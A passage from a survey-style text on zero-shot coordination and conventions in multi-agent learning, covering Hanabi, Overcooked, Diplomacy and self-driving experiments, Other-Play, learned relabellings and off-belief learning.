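Bard and colleagues describe a human tactic of this kind, called the "finesse". In their four-player example, one player tells a second that they hold a 2. The card is a red 2, which can't be played yet because the team hasn't played the red 1, but the second player is likely to assume it is playable and play it. A third player, whose turn comes before the second's, can see the red 2. The sensible explanation for the hint is that the third player holds the red 1, probably as their newest card. They play that card without having received any hint about it, which makes the red 2 playable. The team has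 then played two cards for one hint token.

In the two-player version that the website's community teaches, a player hints about one card to tell their partner to play another card from an agreed position. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays that fit this pattern: right after a colour hint about one card, someone played a different card that no hint had touched. Going by the hints alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

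For all plays made right after a colour hint about another card, the gap was 61.3 percentage points for people and 13.7 for level 5. After rank hints, it was 41.1 and 10.3. Such plays made up 4% of people's plays but only 0.5% of level 5's. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce this kind of hint, because each level interprets past actions as if a fixed earlier policy had chosen them.

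These plays are so rare that they explain only part of the difference between people and level 5. They contribute about 2.2 percentage points to people's overall gap and less than 0.1 to level 5's, calculated by multiplying their share of all plays by their gap. The difference between these contributions is roughly half of the 4.5-point difference between the overall gaps. People also did better with cards that a partner had hinted on an earlier turn, where their gap was 16.8 percentage points and level 5's was 6.4.

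Fukushima and Puphal also trained a network to imitate 1,700 human games and paired it with level 5. The network responded to ordinary colour hints about as well as level 5 does, but its gap after colour hints about other cards was −5.7. They conclude that imitation loses this convention. The test cannot establish this, because level 5 rarely uses such hints in the sense that people do, so even a perfect imitation of a human player might have failed with it.

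### What happens when agents can't use a convention

A large gap in some situation doesn't show how much the team's score depends on it. To measure that dependence, Fukushima and Puphal blocked some of level 5's plays. They sorted plays by features such as the partner's last action, what hints had revealed about the card and how long ago those hints were given. An agent about to make a blocked kind of play had to take its next-best action instead. They replayed the same 1,000 shuffled decks under each restriction.

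Eight kinds of play contributed most to the gap. Blocking them one at a time lowered the average score by amounts that add up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. The gap fell from 21.3 to 14.3 percentage points.

The single blocks lowered the score only slightly because the agents could often use the same information in another way. In a related test, the researchers stopped both agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and the agents played many of the same cards one turn later, with no more failures than usual. When the researchers barred them from ever playing a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

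Blocking any common play disrupts a team, whether or not the play relies on a convention. The most damaging of the eight single blocks lowered the score by 0.39 points, but blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27. Fukushima and Puphal had to extrapolate from smaller random blocks to estimate the disruption from blocking all eight together. Their extrapolation suggests that disruption alone would account for about 1 of the 1.84 points. That estimate doesn't affect the comparison between 1.84 and 0.77. The agents also couldn't retrain, which would probably have recovered some of the loss.

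Level 5's colour-hint convention supports several kinds of play that can partly replace one another, so removing only one of them makes the convention look less important than it is.

### Private and shared conventions

Relying on conventions is not enough to make partners fail. The human pairs had the largest gap, and so relied on conventions the most, yet they failed on only about one play in twenty. This is probably because they shared the same conventions, while each SAD agent had conventions that only its training partner knew.

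The human pairs might also have had private conventions, because many of them played together repeatedly. Fukushima and Puphal checked this by grouping pairs by how many games they had in the collection. Pairs with at least five games had a gap of 26.6 percentage points. The gap was still 22.1 points for pairs with one game together whose players each appeared in no more than two games overall. Some of these pairs may have met in games outside the collection, but the small difference is still consistent with players arriving with a system they had already learned. In the first five turns, before there was much time to work anything out, the gap was 18.3 points for people and 6.8 for level 5.

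People did worse with artificial partners. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 older games in which 228 people each played with one or more of three hand-written programs. Their plays failed 22.7% of the time and had a gap of 16.4 percentage points. With cards that no hint had touched, the results reversed:

| Plays of cards that no hint had touched | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
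|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 68.5% | 22.3% | +46.2 |
| People with programs | 72.2% | 84.3% | −12.2 |

The people who played with the programs were not the players on hanab.live and may have known few conventions, so they may not have tried their usual conventions on programs that lacked them. When a program tends to hint playable cards, the cards it leaves untouched are mostly unplayable, so playing one is riskier than the literal calculation suggests.

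Comparing the three programs avoids the first problem, because many people played with more than one of them. Full and Intentional chose hints by considering how the person would interpret them, while Outer did not. People took similar risks with all three, with predicted failure rates of 38% to 41%, but their plays actually failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap between predicted and actual failure rates with Full, so hints helped them more when the program considered how they would interpret them.

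The best evidence that agents can share conventions across training runs comes from pairing off-belief agents of different levels. Fukushima and Puphal paired each of levels 2 to 5 with each of the others, using 25 combinations of seeds per pair. Average scores ranged from 22.84 to 23.80, and the choice of seeds made little difference. Levels 4 and 5 both relied heavily on conventions, with gaps of about 19 percentage points, yet they averaged 23.80 when paired with each other.

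Level 5 did much worse with level 1, which reads hints literally. They averaged 18.62 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with its own copy. In one set of these games, level 5 kept playing cards right after colour hints, and 13.3% of those plays failed, compared with about 1% when the hint came from its own copy. Level 5 was relying on a meaning that level 1's hints didn't carry.

These results support the view that agents fail with outside partners because their conventions are private, rather than because they use conventions. The support is indirect, since neither paper measured the convention gap of the SAD agents that failed badly in cross-play. The human results also come from people who had chosen to learn a published system, and Fukushima and Puphal caution that people who have never studied it may play quite differently.

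## Human partners and training on human play

Two strangers playing Overcooked have no published conventions to follow, unlike Hanabi players on hanab.live, so an agent that plays with one of them has to fit in with that person's unwritten habits. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested whether self-play agents could do this and whether recordings of human play would help.

### Self-play agents in a kitchen with people

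The researchers used two other kitchens besides Cramped Room, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to some stations, so the pair does best if each takes the work that suits their position. In Coordination Ring, the cooks travel between opposite corners and get in each other's way unless they go round in the same direction.

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and kept 76 games, between 12 and 17 per kitchen. They randomly split each kitchen's games into two sets and trained a model on each by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the action a person took in each situation. One clone was a training partner for agents, and the other, called the human proxy, stood in for people in the tests. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each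 other forever, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

The study compared four kinds of learned agent:

- The self-play agent trained only with itself.
- The population agents trained in groups of three, and the worst of the three was periodically replaced by a modified copy of the best.
- The human-aware agent trained with the first clone.
- The last agent was simply that clone.

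In most kitchens, the human-aware agent first trained in self-play, then gradually switched to training with the clone. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the beginning tended to let it do all the work.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with their own partners, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone, which had only learned to imitate. The human-aware agent did much better. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the proxy itself, to see how much a well-prepared partner could score with it. The self-play agents scored far below that agent, so the proxy's limited skill does not explain their low scores.

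A planning program showed the same pattern in the two kitchens where the researchers could run it. It computed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, and then replanned based on what its partner did. It scored higher with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did with their copies, but it scored much lower with the proxy, partly because its plans assumed that the partner would move as efficiently as possible. Giving the planner an exact model of the proxy improved its score. But a slightly wrong model of the partner could be worse than none, because the two cooks often got stuck in loops when the planner used the other clone as its model.

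The researchers then recruited 60 people and had each play all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population agents (p < 0.01). This analysis leaves out 41 games, including ones in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way on purpose. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = 0.06).

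The differences were smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even if someone was standing in the way. People, unlike the proxy, could learn to step aside. In Coordination Ring, the agent usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The human-aware agent kept to the shorter path when fetching a soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

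The pattern was weakest in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor models of people. A pair of clones scored well below an average human pair in these layouts, so an agent that trained with a clone learned to expect the wrong things from its partner. In one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the problem was the agent's own training, which produced a cook that left most of the hard work to its partner.

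Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for the gain. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it might help only by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, because the population agents should also have had wider experience, and a planner can handle any situation. The first reason is fairly weak, since three agents that train together can easily develop the same habits. The researchers accepted that wide enough experience might recover most of the loss, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues later tested such a method with people in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021).

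*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the recordings to build its clones. The training partner is built from 9 to 14 games per kitchen, and the proxy used in the final tests is built from only 3 to 5.

### Why the rules are not enough

Better training methods might reduce the need for recordings of human play, but in some games they can't remove it. In a country where everyone drives on the left, a method given only the rules of the left-or-right game will still produce agents that drive on the right in half its runs. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues also tried with people in Hanabi, steers agents away from arbitrary choices, but a driver has to choose a side.

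An agent generally needs far less data to find out which convention a group uses than to learn the game from scratch. One look at traffic, for example, shows which side of the road people drive on. Similarly, suppose a speaker has 20 symbols and uses a different one to name each of three landmarks. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, but a listener can identify the right one after seeing the speaker name each landmark once. The listener may still have a lot to learn about reaching the landmarks, but it can practise that in simulation.

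Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, turned this idea into a training method. The agent first obtains a small set of observations of the group it will join. Each observation records a situation and the action that some member took in it. The agent then trains by self-play in a simulation, where each simulated player i maximises

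(expected reward) + λ · Σ log πᵢ(a | s), summed over the observed pairs (s, a) for player i.

Here πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that player i's policy gives to action a in situation s. The second term is the usual imitation objective, which grows as the policy gives more probability to the actions the group took. The constant λ sets this term's weight.

The two-option matching game shows how a little data can change the outcome. Let both players choose A with probability p. If each player has one observation of someone choosing A, the rate at which p changes goes from 2p − 1 to

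2p − 1 + λ/p.

With λ = 0.1, the rate is positive for any p above about 0.36. A team that starts at p = 0.4 would have ended at B without the data, but now ends at A. If λ is more than 1/8, every team ends at A.

With λ = 0.1, however, a team that starts at 0.3 stops at about 0.14, where the pull of the data balances the pull of the reward. This point is not an equilibrium of the original game. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that the extra term can create false solutions like this one, and that reducing λ to zero during training would remove them. In their experiments, a fixed λ of 1 caused no obvious problems.

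They also proved a result for a simpler kind of learning, in which two players take turns switching to a best response. The result applies to games where a player has more reason to follow a convention the more closely the partner follows it. If the players start with random policies, then change them to match observations of the convention, they still reach it from every starting point that would have led there without the observations. The right observation also lets them reach it from new starting points.

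### Three experiments with a small sample

In the first experiment, ten cars drove around a grid to reach their goals, with a penalty for collisions. Over 20 self-play runs, some groups of cars adopted the convention of keeping left and others of keeping right. A car trained in one convention did badly among nine cars that followed the other. With 20 observations, two for each car, the new method produced a car that fitted in. Imitating the same 20 observations without self-play did not produce a good driver.

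The second experiment used the game with 20 symbols and three landmarks. The speaker knows which landmark is the goal, and the listener has to move to it. Speakers and listeners from separate self-play runs did poorly together. Imitation alone was enough to train a speaker, which only has to learn three symbols, but it failed badly for a listener, which also has to learn how to move. Adding a fairly small number of observations to self-play produced good listeners.

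The third was a stag hunt, in which the two conventions are not equally good. Two players can each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. A player who reaches the stag alone gets nothing. Self-play never led to joint hunting, because an agent gains nothing from hunting until its partner has learned to hunt too. Lerer and Peysakhovich created hunters by training agents with different payoffs, then used observations of them to train new agents in the original game. With a moderate number of observations, the new agents often learned to hunt, and they scored more with the hunters than two self-play agents scored with each other. So observations can also lead an agent to a better convention than self-play would.

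All the partners in these experiments were trained agents that already followed a single stable convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed this deliberately, because it greatly reduces the number of policies that could explain the data. Carroll and colleagues did not want to assume this about people, who make mistakes and may not be in equilibrium, so they used recordings of human play only to build a partner. They then trained their agent to score well with that partner instead of imitating it.

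### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a much harder test than either of these. Seven players command units on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, even a rival's, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the move. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to form alliances through their moves. In a draw, the players share one point in proportion to the square of the number of centres each controls. Seven equally good players would therefore average 1/7, or 14.3%.

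Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, by self-play without any human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA uses one network to propose a manageable number of them and another to evaluate the positions they lead to. It then computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals and plays it.

In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 78%, after a correction to reduce the effect of chance. This version is zero-sum, so DORA did not need to share any conventions with its opponents. (It was still a long way from an exact equilibrium. An opponent trained specifically to beat it won more than 85% of games.)

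The seven-player results were very different. In each test, one agent played with six copies of another. DipNet and SearchBot are earlier programs that learned from human games, and SearchBot also looks one turn ahead. The human-started agent learned by much the same method as DORA, but it started with networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained proposals during its training games.

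| One copy of | With six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

DORA did better than average among DipNets, which are weak players, but slightly worse than average among SearchBots. SearchBot scored almost nothing among six DORAs, and so did a DORA from another run. SearchBot's skill could explain DORA's result among SearchBots, but a difference in skill is unlikely to explain why the two DORAs, which learned by the same method, each did so badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs probably reach different equilibria. They give the example of two allies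 who must agree on which one attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works, but an agent that has learned one will fail among players who use the other.

### A penalty for straying from human play

One simple possible remedy is to train an agent on human play and then improve it by self-play, though self-play can gradually move the agent away from its starting point. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that agents without a constraint to keep them close to human play became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, even if they had started from a human-trained network.

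Their remedy was a penalty that stays in force throughout training. Let τ be a policy trained to imitate people, and u the agent's expected payoff. With policy π, the agent maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It becomes large when the agent often does something that people hardly ever do. If Q(a) is the value of action a against fixed opponents, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

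τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose action X 99% of the time and Y 1% of the time. If the two are equally good, the agent keeps the 99 to 1 ratio for any λ. If Y is worth 0.1 more, the agent chooses it 2.7% of the time when λ = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time when λ = 0.01. The penalty therefore makes the agent follow the human convention when the choice is arbitrary, and with a small λ the agent can still correct human mistakes.

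No single λ fits every player, because some people play closer to the typical human style than others. The researchers therefore had each simulated player draw λ from several values. During play, their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that its opponents vary in this way, but mostly uses a very small λ itself. They trained two versions, with a stronger penalty in Diplodocus-High than in Diplodocus-Low.

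They tested both versions in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. For comparison, the researchers also entered DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to respond as well as possible to an imitation of human play, much like the human-aware cook in Overcooked. Each agent played 50 games. The table also shows the agents' scores in a separate test among a mixed group of programs.

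| Agent | Score with people | Rank among 43 regular players | Score with other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength, and cover the people and agents who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error. Diplodocus-High beat DORA by 14 points, and the standard error of the difference was about 5, so the tournament is good evidence that human data helped. It did not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence that the penalty works better than a best response to an imitation comes mainly from the games among programs. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three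 picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot scored lower because it was trained to exploit an imitation of human play that makes bad blunders more often than people do. An agent trained this way learns to rely on mistakes that people rarely make.

When playing with people, DORA, which was trained purely by self-play, scored close to the 14.3% that an average player would get. Its score did not collapse as those of SAD agents did in Hanabi. Diplomacy is partly tactical, and good tactics probably made up for some of what DORA lost by misunderstanding the other players.

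### Driving

Driving seems to be a counterexample, since it requires constant coordination and self-play has done well at it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained drivers by large-scale self-play in their Gigaflow system. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as showing that robust and naturalistic driving can emerge this way.

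Their own method, NOMAD, uses self-play to adapt a driver from one city to another. NOMAD does use human demonstrations, despite the paper's title, but only from the first city. In the main experiment, the researchers trained an imitation policy on 3,200 nine-second traffic scenes from Boston, eight hours in total. They then built a simulator from Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, and trained the policy in it by self-play.

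A car received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. As in Diplomacy, a penalty kept the policy close to the human imitation policy, but it used the opposite divergence, D(τ ‖ π), which becomes large when the agent stops doing something that people often do. The table compares the resulting drivers in Singapore. Success is the share of cars that reach their goals, and realism is how closely the driving matches recorded human driving in features such as speed, distance from other cars and staying on the road.

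| Driver | Human driving data | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Boston | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation | Singapore | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, best versions | Boston | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Replay of recorded human driving | Singapore | 88% | 0.806 |

Wang and colleagues also trained a driver from scratch in the Singapore simulator, with the same reward but no human data. It reached its goals almost every time and drove more realistically than either imitation policy, but less realistically than NOMAD. Its speeds and accelerations were particularly unlike human ones. Self-play alone was therefore enough to complete the task, and the human data mostly improved driving style.

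These results are weaker evidence about conventions than they seem, because NOMAD's map includes the direction of traffic. Boston drives on the right and Singapore on the left, and Lerer and Peysakhovich's cars could not work out this kind of choice for themselves. A policy trained in Singapore and moved to Boston without NOMAD's adaptation kept to the left, and in one test scene it caused a head-on collision.

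Most of the improvement also had little to do with other drivers. In Singapore, NOMAD reduced the share of cars that failed to reach their goals from 57.7% to 7.7%. Failures from leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, while those from collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The same policy controlled every moving car in these tests, so the success rates are self-play scores. They show that a car can drive safely among copies of itself on unfamiliar roads, but they don't measure how well it drives among people who have other ideas about when to give way. Wang and colleagues list local driving culture and social conventions among the things that a map can't fully capture.

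Driving differs from Hanabi because road markings and traffic rules settle many choices in advance. Any simulator that includes them therefore contains many human conventions, even without recordings of human driving. A Hanabi simulator contains only the rules of the game, which don't settle what a player means by a blue hint.

### Human proxies in Hanabi

Testing agents with people is expensive, so researchers increasingly use models cloned from human play instead. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), which Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues published in 2025, pairs agents with such models in Hanabi. It also provides an open collection of games, including the 1,858 two-player games mentioned earlier.

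A clone can only learn what its data contain, and the open games are an unusually successful sample. Their average score is 23.45, compared with 18.52 in the broader collection from the same website that Fukushima and Puphal analysed. In most respects the two collections show the same conventions in the same situations. But the plays that depend most on a shared understanding are rarer in the open games:

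| Kind of play | Broader collection | AH2AC2 open games |
|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint about a different card | 2.64% | 1.08% |
| Right after a rank hint about a different card | 1.33% | 0.81% |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Older card, with no hint about it | 2.5% | 0.7% |

At about 24 plays per game, 1.08% is one play in every four games. A network trained on these games gets few examples of the convention that most clearly separates people from off-belief agents. It also gets no examples of games in which the team lost its last life because of a misread hint, so it has little chance to learn what people do when cooperation is going badly.

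More data would help with rare conventions, but clones have other weaknesses. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in chess, Go and Diplomacy, clones play worse than the people they imitate. An agent may therefore score poorly with a proxy but do well with a more capable human partner. Carroll and colleagues' proxy also made self-play agents look worse than they were, because it couldn't learn to work around their habits as people did.

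A clone can also blend different people into a partner who resembles none of them. Suppose half of all people always choose A in the two-option game and the other half always choose B. A clone that ignores the history of the game, as Carroll and colleagues' clones did, learns to choose A half the time in every round. Whatever an agent does, it succeeds with this clone half the time on average, so it has no reason to learn to copy its partner's previous choice. With the people themselves, copying would succeed every time from the second round on.

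## Training methods that remove arbitrary choices

An agent can learn a group's convention from recordings of human play, but developers don't always have recordings or know who the partners will be. In those cases, they can try to train agents that don't depend on arbitrary choices. Other-Play discourages choices between options that differ only in their labels. Off-belief learning prevents private codes by fixing in advance how agents interpret each other's past actions.

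### Playing with a relabelled partner

Other-Play is self-play in which each agent gets its own random relabelling of the game at the start of every training game. Shuffling the five colours in Hanabi leaves the rules unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used the 120 possible orders of the colours as relabellings. A card that looks blue to one agent may look red to its partner.

Suppose the agents' shared policy treats a blue hint as an instruction to play the newest card. When Alice gives a hint that looks blue to her, it is equally likely to look like any of the five colours to Bob, so he sees it as blue only a fifth of the time. This makes the convention nearly useless, so training is unlikely to reinforce it.

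In the two-option matching game, relabelling stops a small preference for one option from growing. If the partner's policy chooses A with probability q, swapping the labels changes that probability to 1 − q. The swap happens half the time, so the partner's average probability of choosing A is 1/2. In self-play, the first player's probability of choosing A changed at the rate 2q − 1, but with a relabelled partner the rate is zero for any q.

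For the general case, let φ be a symmetry of the game and φ(π) the policy that does under the new labels what π does under the old ones. Other-Play looks for the policy π that maximises

the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries φ.

In the lever game, always pulling the same one of the nine equal levers scores only 1/9 by this measure, while pulling the odd lever scores 0.9, so Other-Play selects the odd lever.

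The Other-Play objective is also the expected score of two players who follow the same policy but each choose labels independently at random. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes their score, so J(π, φ(π)) = J(ψ(π), ψ(φ(π))) for any symmetry ψ. If φ and ψ are both random, ψ(π) and ψ(φ(π)) are two independent random relabellings of π.

Hu and colleagues concluded that if one developer uses Other-Play, the partner's developer can do no better than to use it too, and that no other method would give better results if both developers used it. Their proof assumes that Other-Play has only one best policy, counting relabelled versions as the same policy, which is not always true.

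### Scores with agents and with people

Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of the SAD agents in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32, and that of the agents that also had the extra prediction task from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed at about 24 in both cases.

After Other-Play training, SAD agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complicated networks developed different strategies and did worse together.

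Hu and colleagues then tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with the existing self-play agent, and was told nothing about either. Half played with the Other-Play agent first. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent, so that a lucky deck would help both agents equally.

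| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which it scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The agents tied on the other two decks. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The averages would be lower under the standard rules, because Hu and colleagues let teams that lost all their lives keep their points.

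Such a large difference would have been hard to predict from the cross-play scores, because the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with other seeds, only about a point less than the Other-Play group's average. The Other-Play agent's score with people was close to that of an earlier hand-written agent designed to play well with people, which averaged about 15. The test is good evidence that Other-Play improves on this self-play agent, but it doesn't show that Other-Play agents are better partners than hand-written ones.

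### When nobody knows the symmetries

Hu and colleagues gave their agents the list of Hanabi's colour symmetries, which is easy to write down. In other games, the symmetries may be hard to find. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding all of them is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to determine whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels.

Muglich and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for expected return symmetries, which are relabellings that preserve the scores of good policies, whether or not they preserve the rules. In a simple example, two players earn 1 point immediately if they match on one option, or 1 point a step later if they match on the other. The rules treat the options differently, so swapping them is not a symmetry of the game. But both conventions score 1, so separate training runs could settle on different ones.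 Other-Play would protect against this clash if it used the swap, but not if it used only the game's true symmetries.

In Hanabi, each agent learns its own relabellings in three steps:

1. It trains six policies by self-play and freezes them.
2. It picks a pair of actions to swap, then trains a network to alter the policies' observations so that they still score well after the swap. It repeats this for 64 random pairs.
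3. It keeps the 11 relabellings that best preserve the scores and uses them for Other-Play training.

The five agents in each group did this independently, so they didn't share a list of relabellings.

| Training in Hanabi | Self-play score | Average cross-play score | Median cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-Play with the 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
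| Other-Play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

Muglich and colleagues used a different learning algorithm from SAD, so the score of 8.61 does not contradict the higher Other-Play scores of 2020. In their experiment, the learned relabellings were far more useful than the true symmetries. They attribute this to the learned relabellings connecting policies that differ in strategy as well as in labels, so an agent trains to work with a wider range of partners.

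With no relabellings, Other-Play is the same as self-play. But the range of relabellings can also be too wide. If an agent had to prepare for every possible transformation of its policy, most of its training partners would play badly, and it would learn the best response to a random player.

The results in OvercookedV2 may show this kind of drawback. The learned relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. About 135 of the roughly 144 points by which the gap shrank came from agents doing worse with their own partners. Muglich and colleagues present the smaller gap as more consistent coordination, which is true, but 15.8 is still a poor score when agents with a shared convention could reach 162. They also acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the policies from which it learns the relabellings.

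Symmetries can also be useful after training. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) built a game's known symmetries into the network and used the same technique to improve the coordination of trained policies. In the later experiments, averaging each policy over its relabelled versions raised the median cross-play score of the ordinary Other-Play agents from 8.14 to 8.70 with the true symmetries, and to 9.91 with the learned ones. The median for the plain self-play agents stayed near zero.

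### Several best policies

Even with the right symmetries, Other-Play can have more than one best policy. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game with two levers. In each round, two players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Each sees the other's first choice before the second round.

The levers are identical, so both players have to choose at random in the first round and average 0. If they fail to match, they choose at random again. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, which is the problem that Goyal and Janssen raised about precedents. Either plan earns an average of 0.5 over the whole game if both players follow it, but the average falls to −0.5 if one repeats and the other switches. If each plan emerges in half of all training runs, the expected cross-play score is 0.

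Relabelling doesn't solve this problem, because swapping the names of the two levers leaves both plans, "repeat" and "switch", unchanged. Muglich and colleagues' learned relabellings fail in this game for the same reason, though both methods work with three levers. After a match on one of three levers, "switch" could mean either of the other two, so repeating is the only reliable plan.

Treutlein and colleagues used this example to test Hu and colleagues' claim that Other-Play is optimal, but first they had to define the problem exactly. In their "label-free coordination game", each developer receives a copy of the same game with its own random labels. The developers may agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels. Each trains a team on their own copy and keeps one player. The kept players are translated back to the original labels and play together. The label-free coordination problem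 is to find the algorithm that gives the highest expected score when every developer uses it.

An Other-Play algorithm that sometimes learns "repeat" and sometimes "switch" does not solve this problem. Treutlein and colleagues suggest the same weakness may explain why the SAD agents trained with Other-Play scored over 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play. They didn't test this in Hanabi, and the better results with simple networks suggest the learning process matters too.

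Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaker to Other-Play. Each developer trains several policies with Other-Play, gives each policy a number that doesn't depend on the labels, and keeps the policy with the highest number. To compute the numbers, the researchers rewrote the record of each game in a form without labels and fed it to an untrained network whose weights were random but the same for every developer. They proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaker is optimal for the label-free problem. In the two-lever game, choosing among 32 policies this way brought the cross-play score close to the maximum.

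Treutlein and colleagues did not find this answer satisfactory. Developers who agree on a random network have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. A preference for simple plans would be easier to defend, and in the two-lever game it might favour repeating.

Sometimes no tie-breaker seems natural. In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, two players try to match on one of two levers in each of the first two rounds, and one player has an extra task in the third. The extra task distinguishes the players, so the best Other-Play policies use it to decide which player switches levers after a mismatch. Nothing about the task indicates whether the player who has it should switch or stay. The researchers would prefer both players to choose at random after a mismatch, but random choice lowers the expected score, so an optimal solution to the label-free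 problem can't use it.

"A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination" concludes that the label-free problem is the wrong problem to solve. It proposes instead that developers share only high-level ideas for an algorithm, not its code, settings or random seeds. The paper acknowledges that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, so this version has no exact mathematical statement.

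### Fixing the meaning of past actions

Relabelling also leaves some private codes intact. One of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play their fifth card. Shuffling the colours doesn't affect this code, because all five colours mean the same thing.

Off-belief learning avoids such codes without using symmetries. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, start from a base policy, π₀, that chooses its actions at random. They train a new policy, π₁, that interprets everything that has happened so far as if π₀ had done it, but assumes that everyone will play π₁ from now on. An agent that has observed h gives action a the value

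Q(a | h) = Σ P₀(s | h) · V(a, s), summed over the possible hidden situations s.

P₀(s | h) is the probability of situation s if π₀ had chosen all the past actions. V(a, s) is the expected score if the agent takes action a in situation s and everyone then follows π₁. The new policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a small constant, so it chooses the best action nearly every time.

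The result is the level 1 policy. Hu and colleagues then repeat the procedure with level 1 as the base policy to get level 2, and so on.

Level 1 reads hints literally because a random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about why they gave it. Suppose again that Bob's newest card is playable 30% of the time. A random Alice is as likely to hint red when the card is playable as when it isn't, say 10% of the time in both cases. After a red hint, the probability that the card is playable is still

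(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.3.

The rules guarantee that Bob learns which of his cards are red. Alice expects him to use this information well, so she still has a reason to give informative hints.

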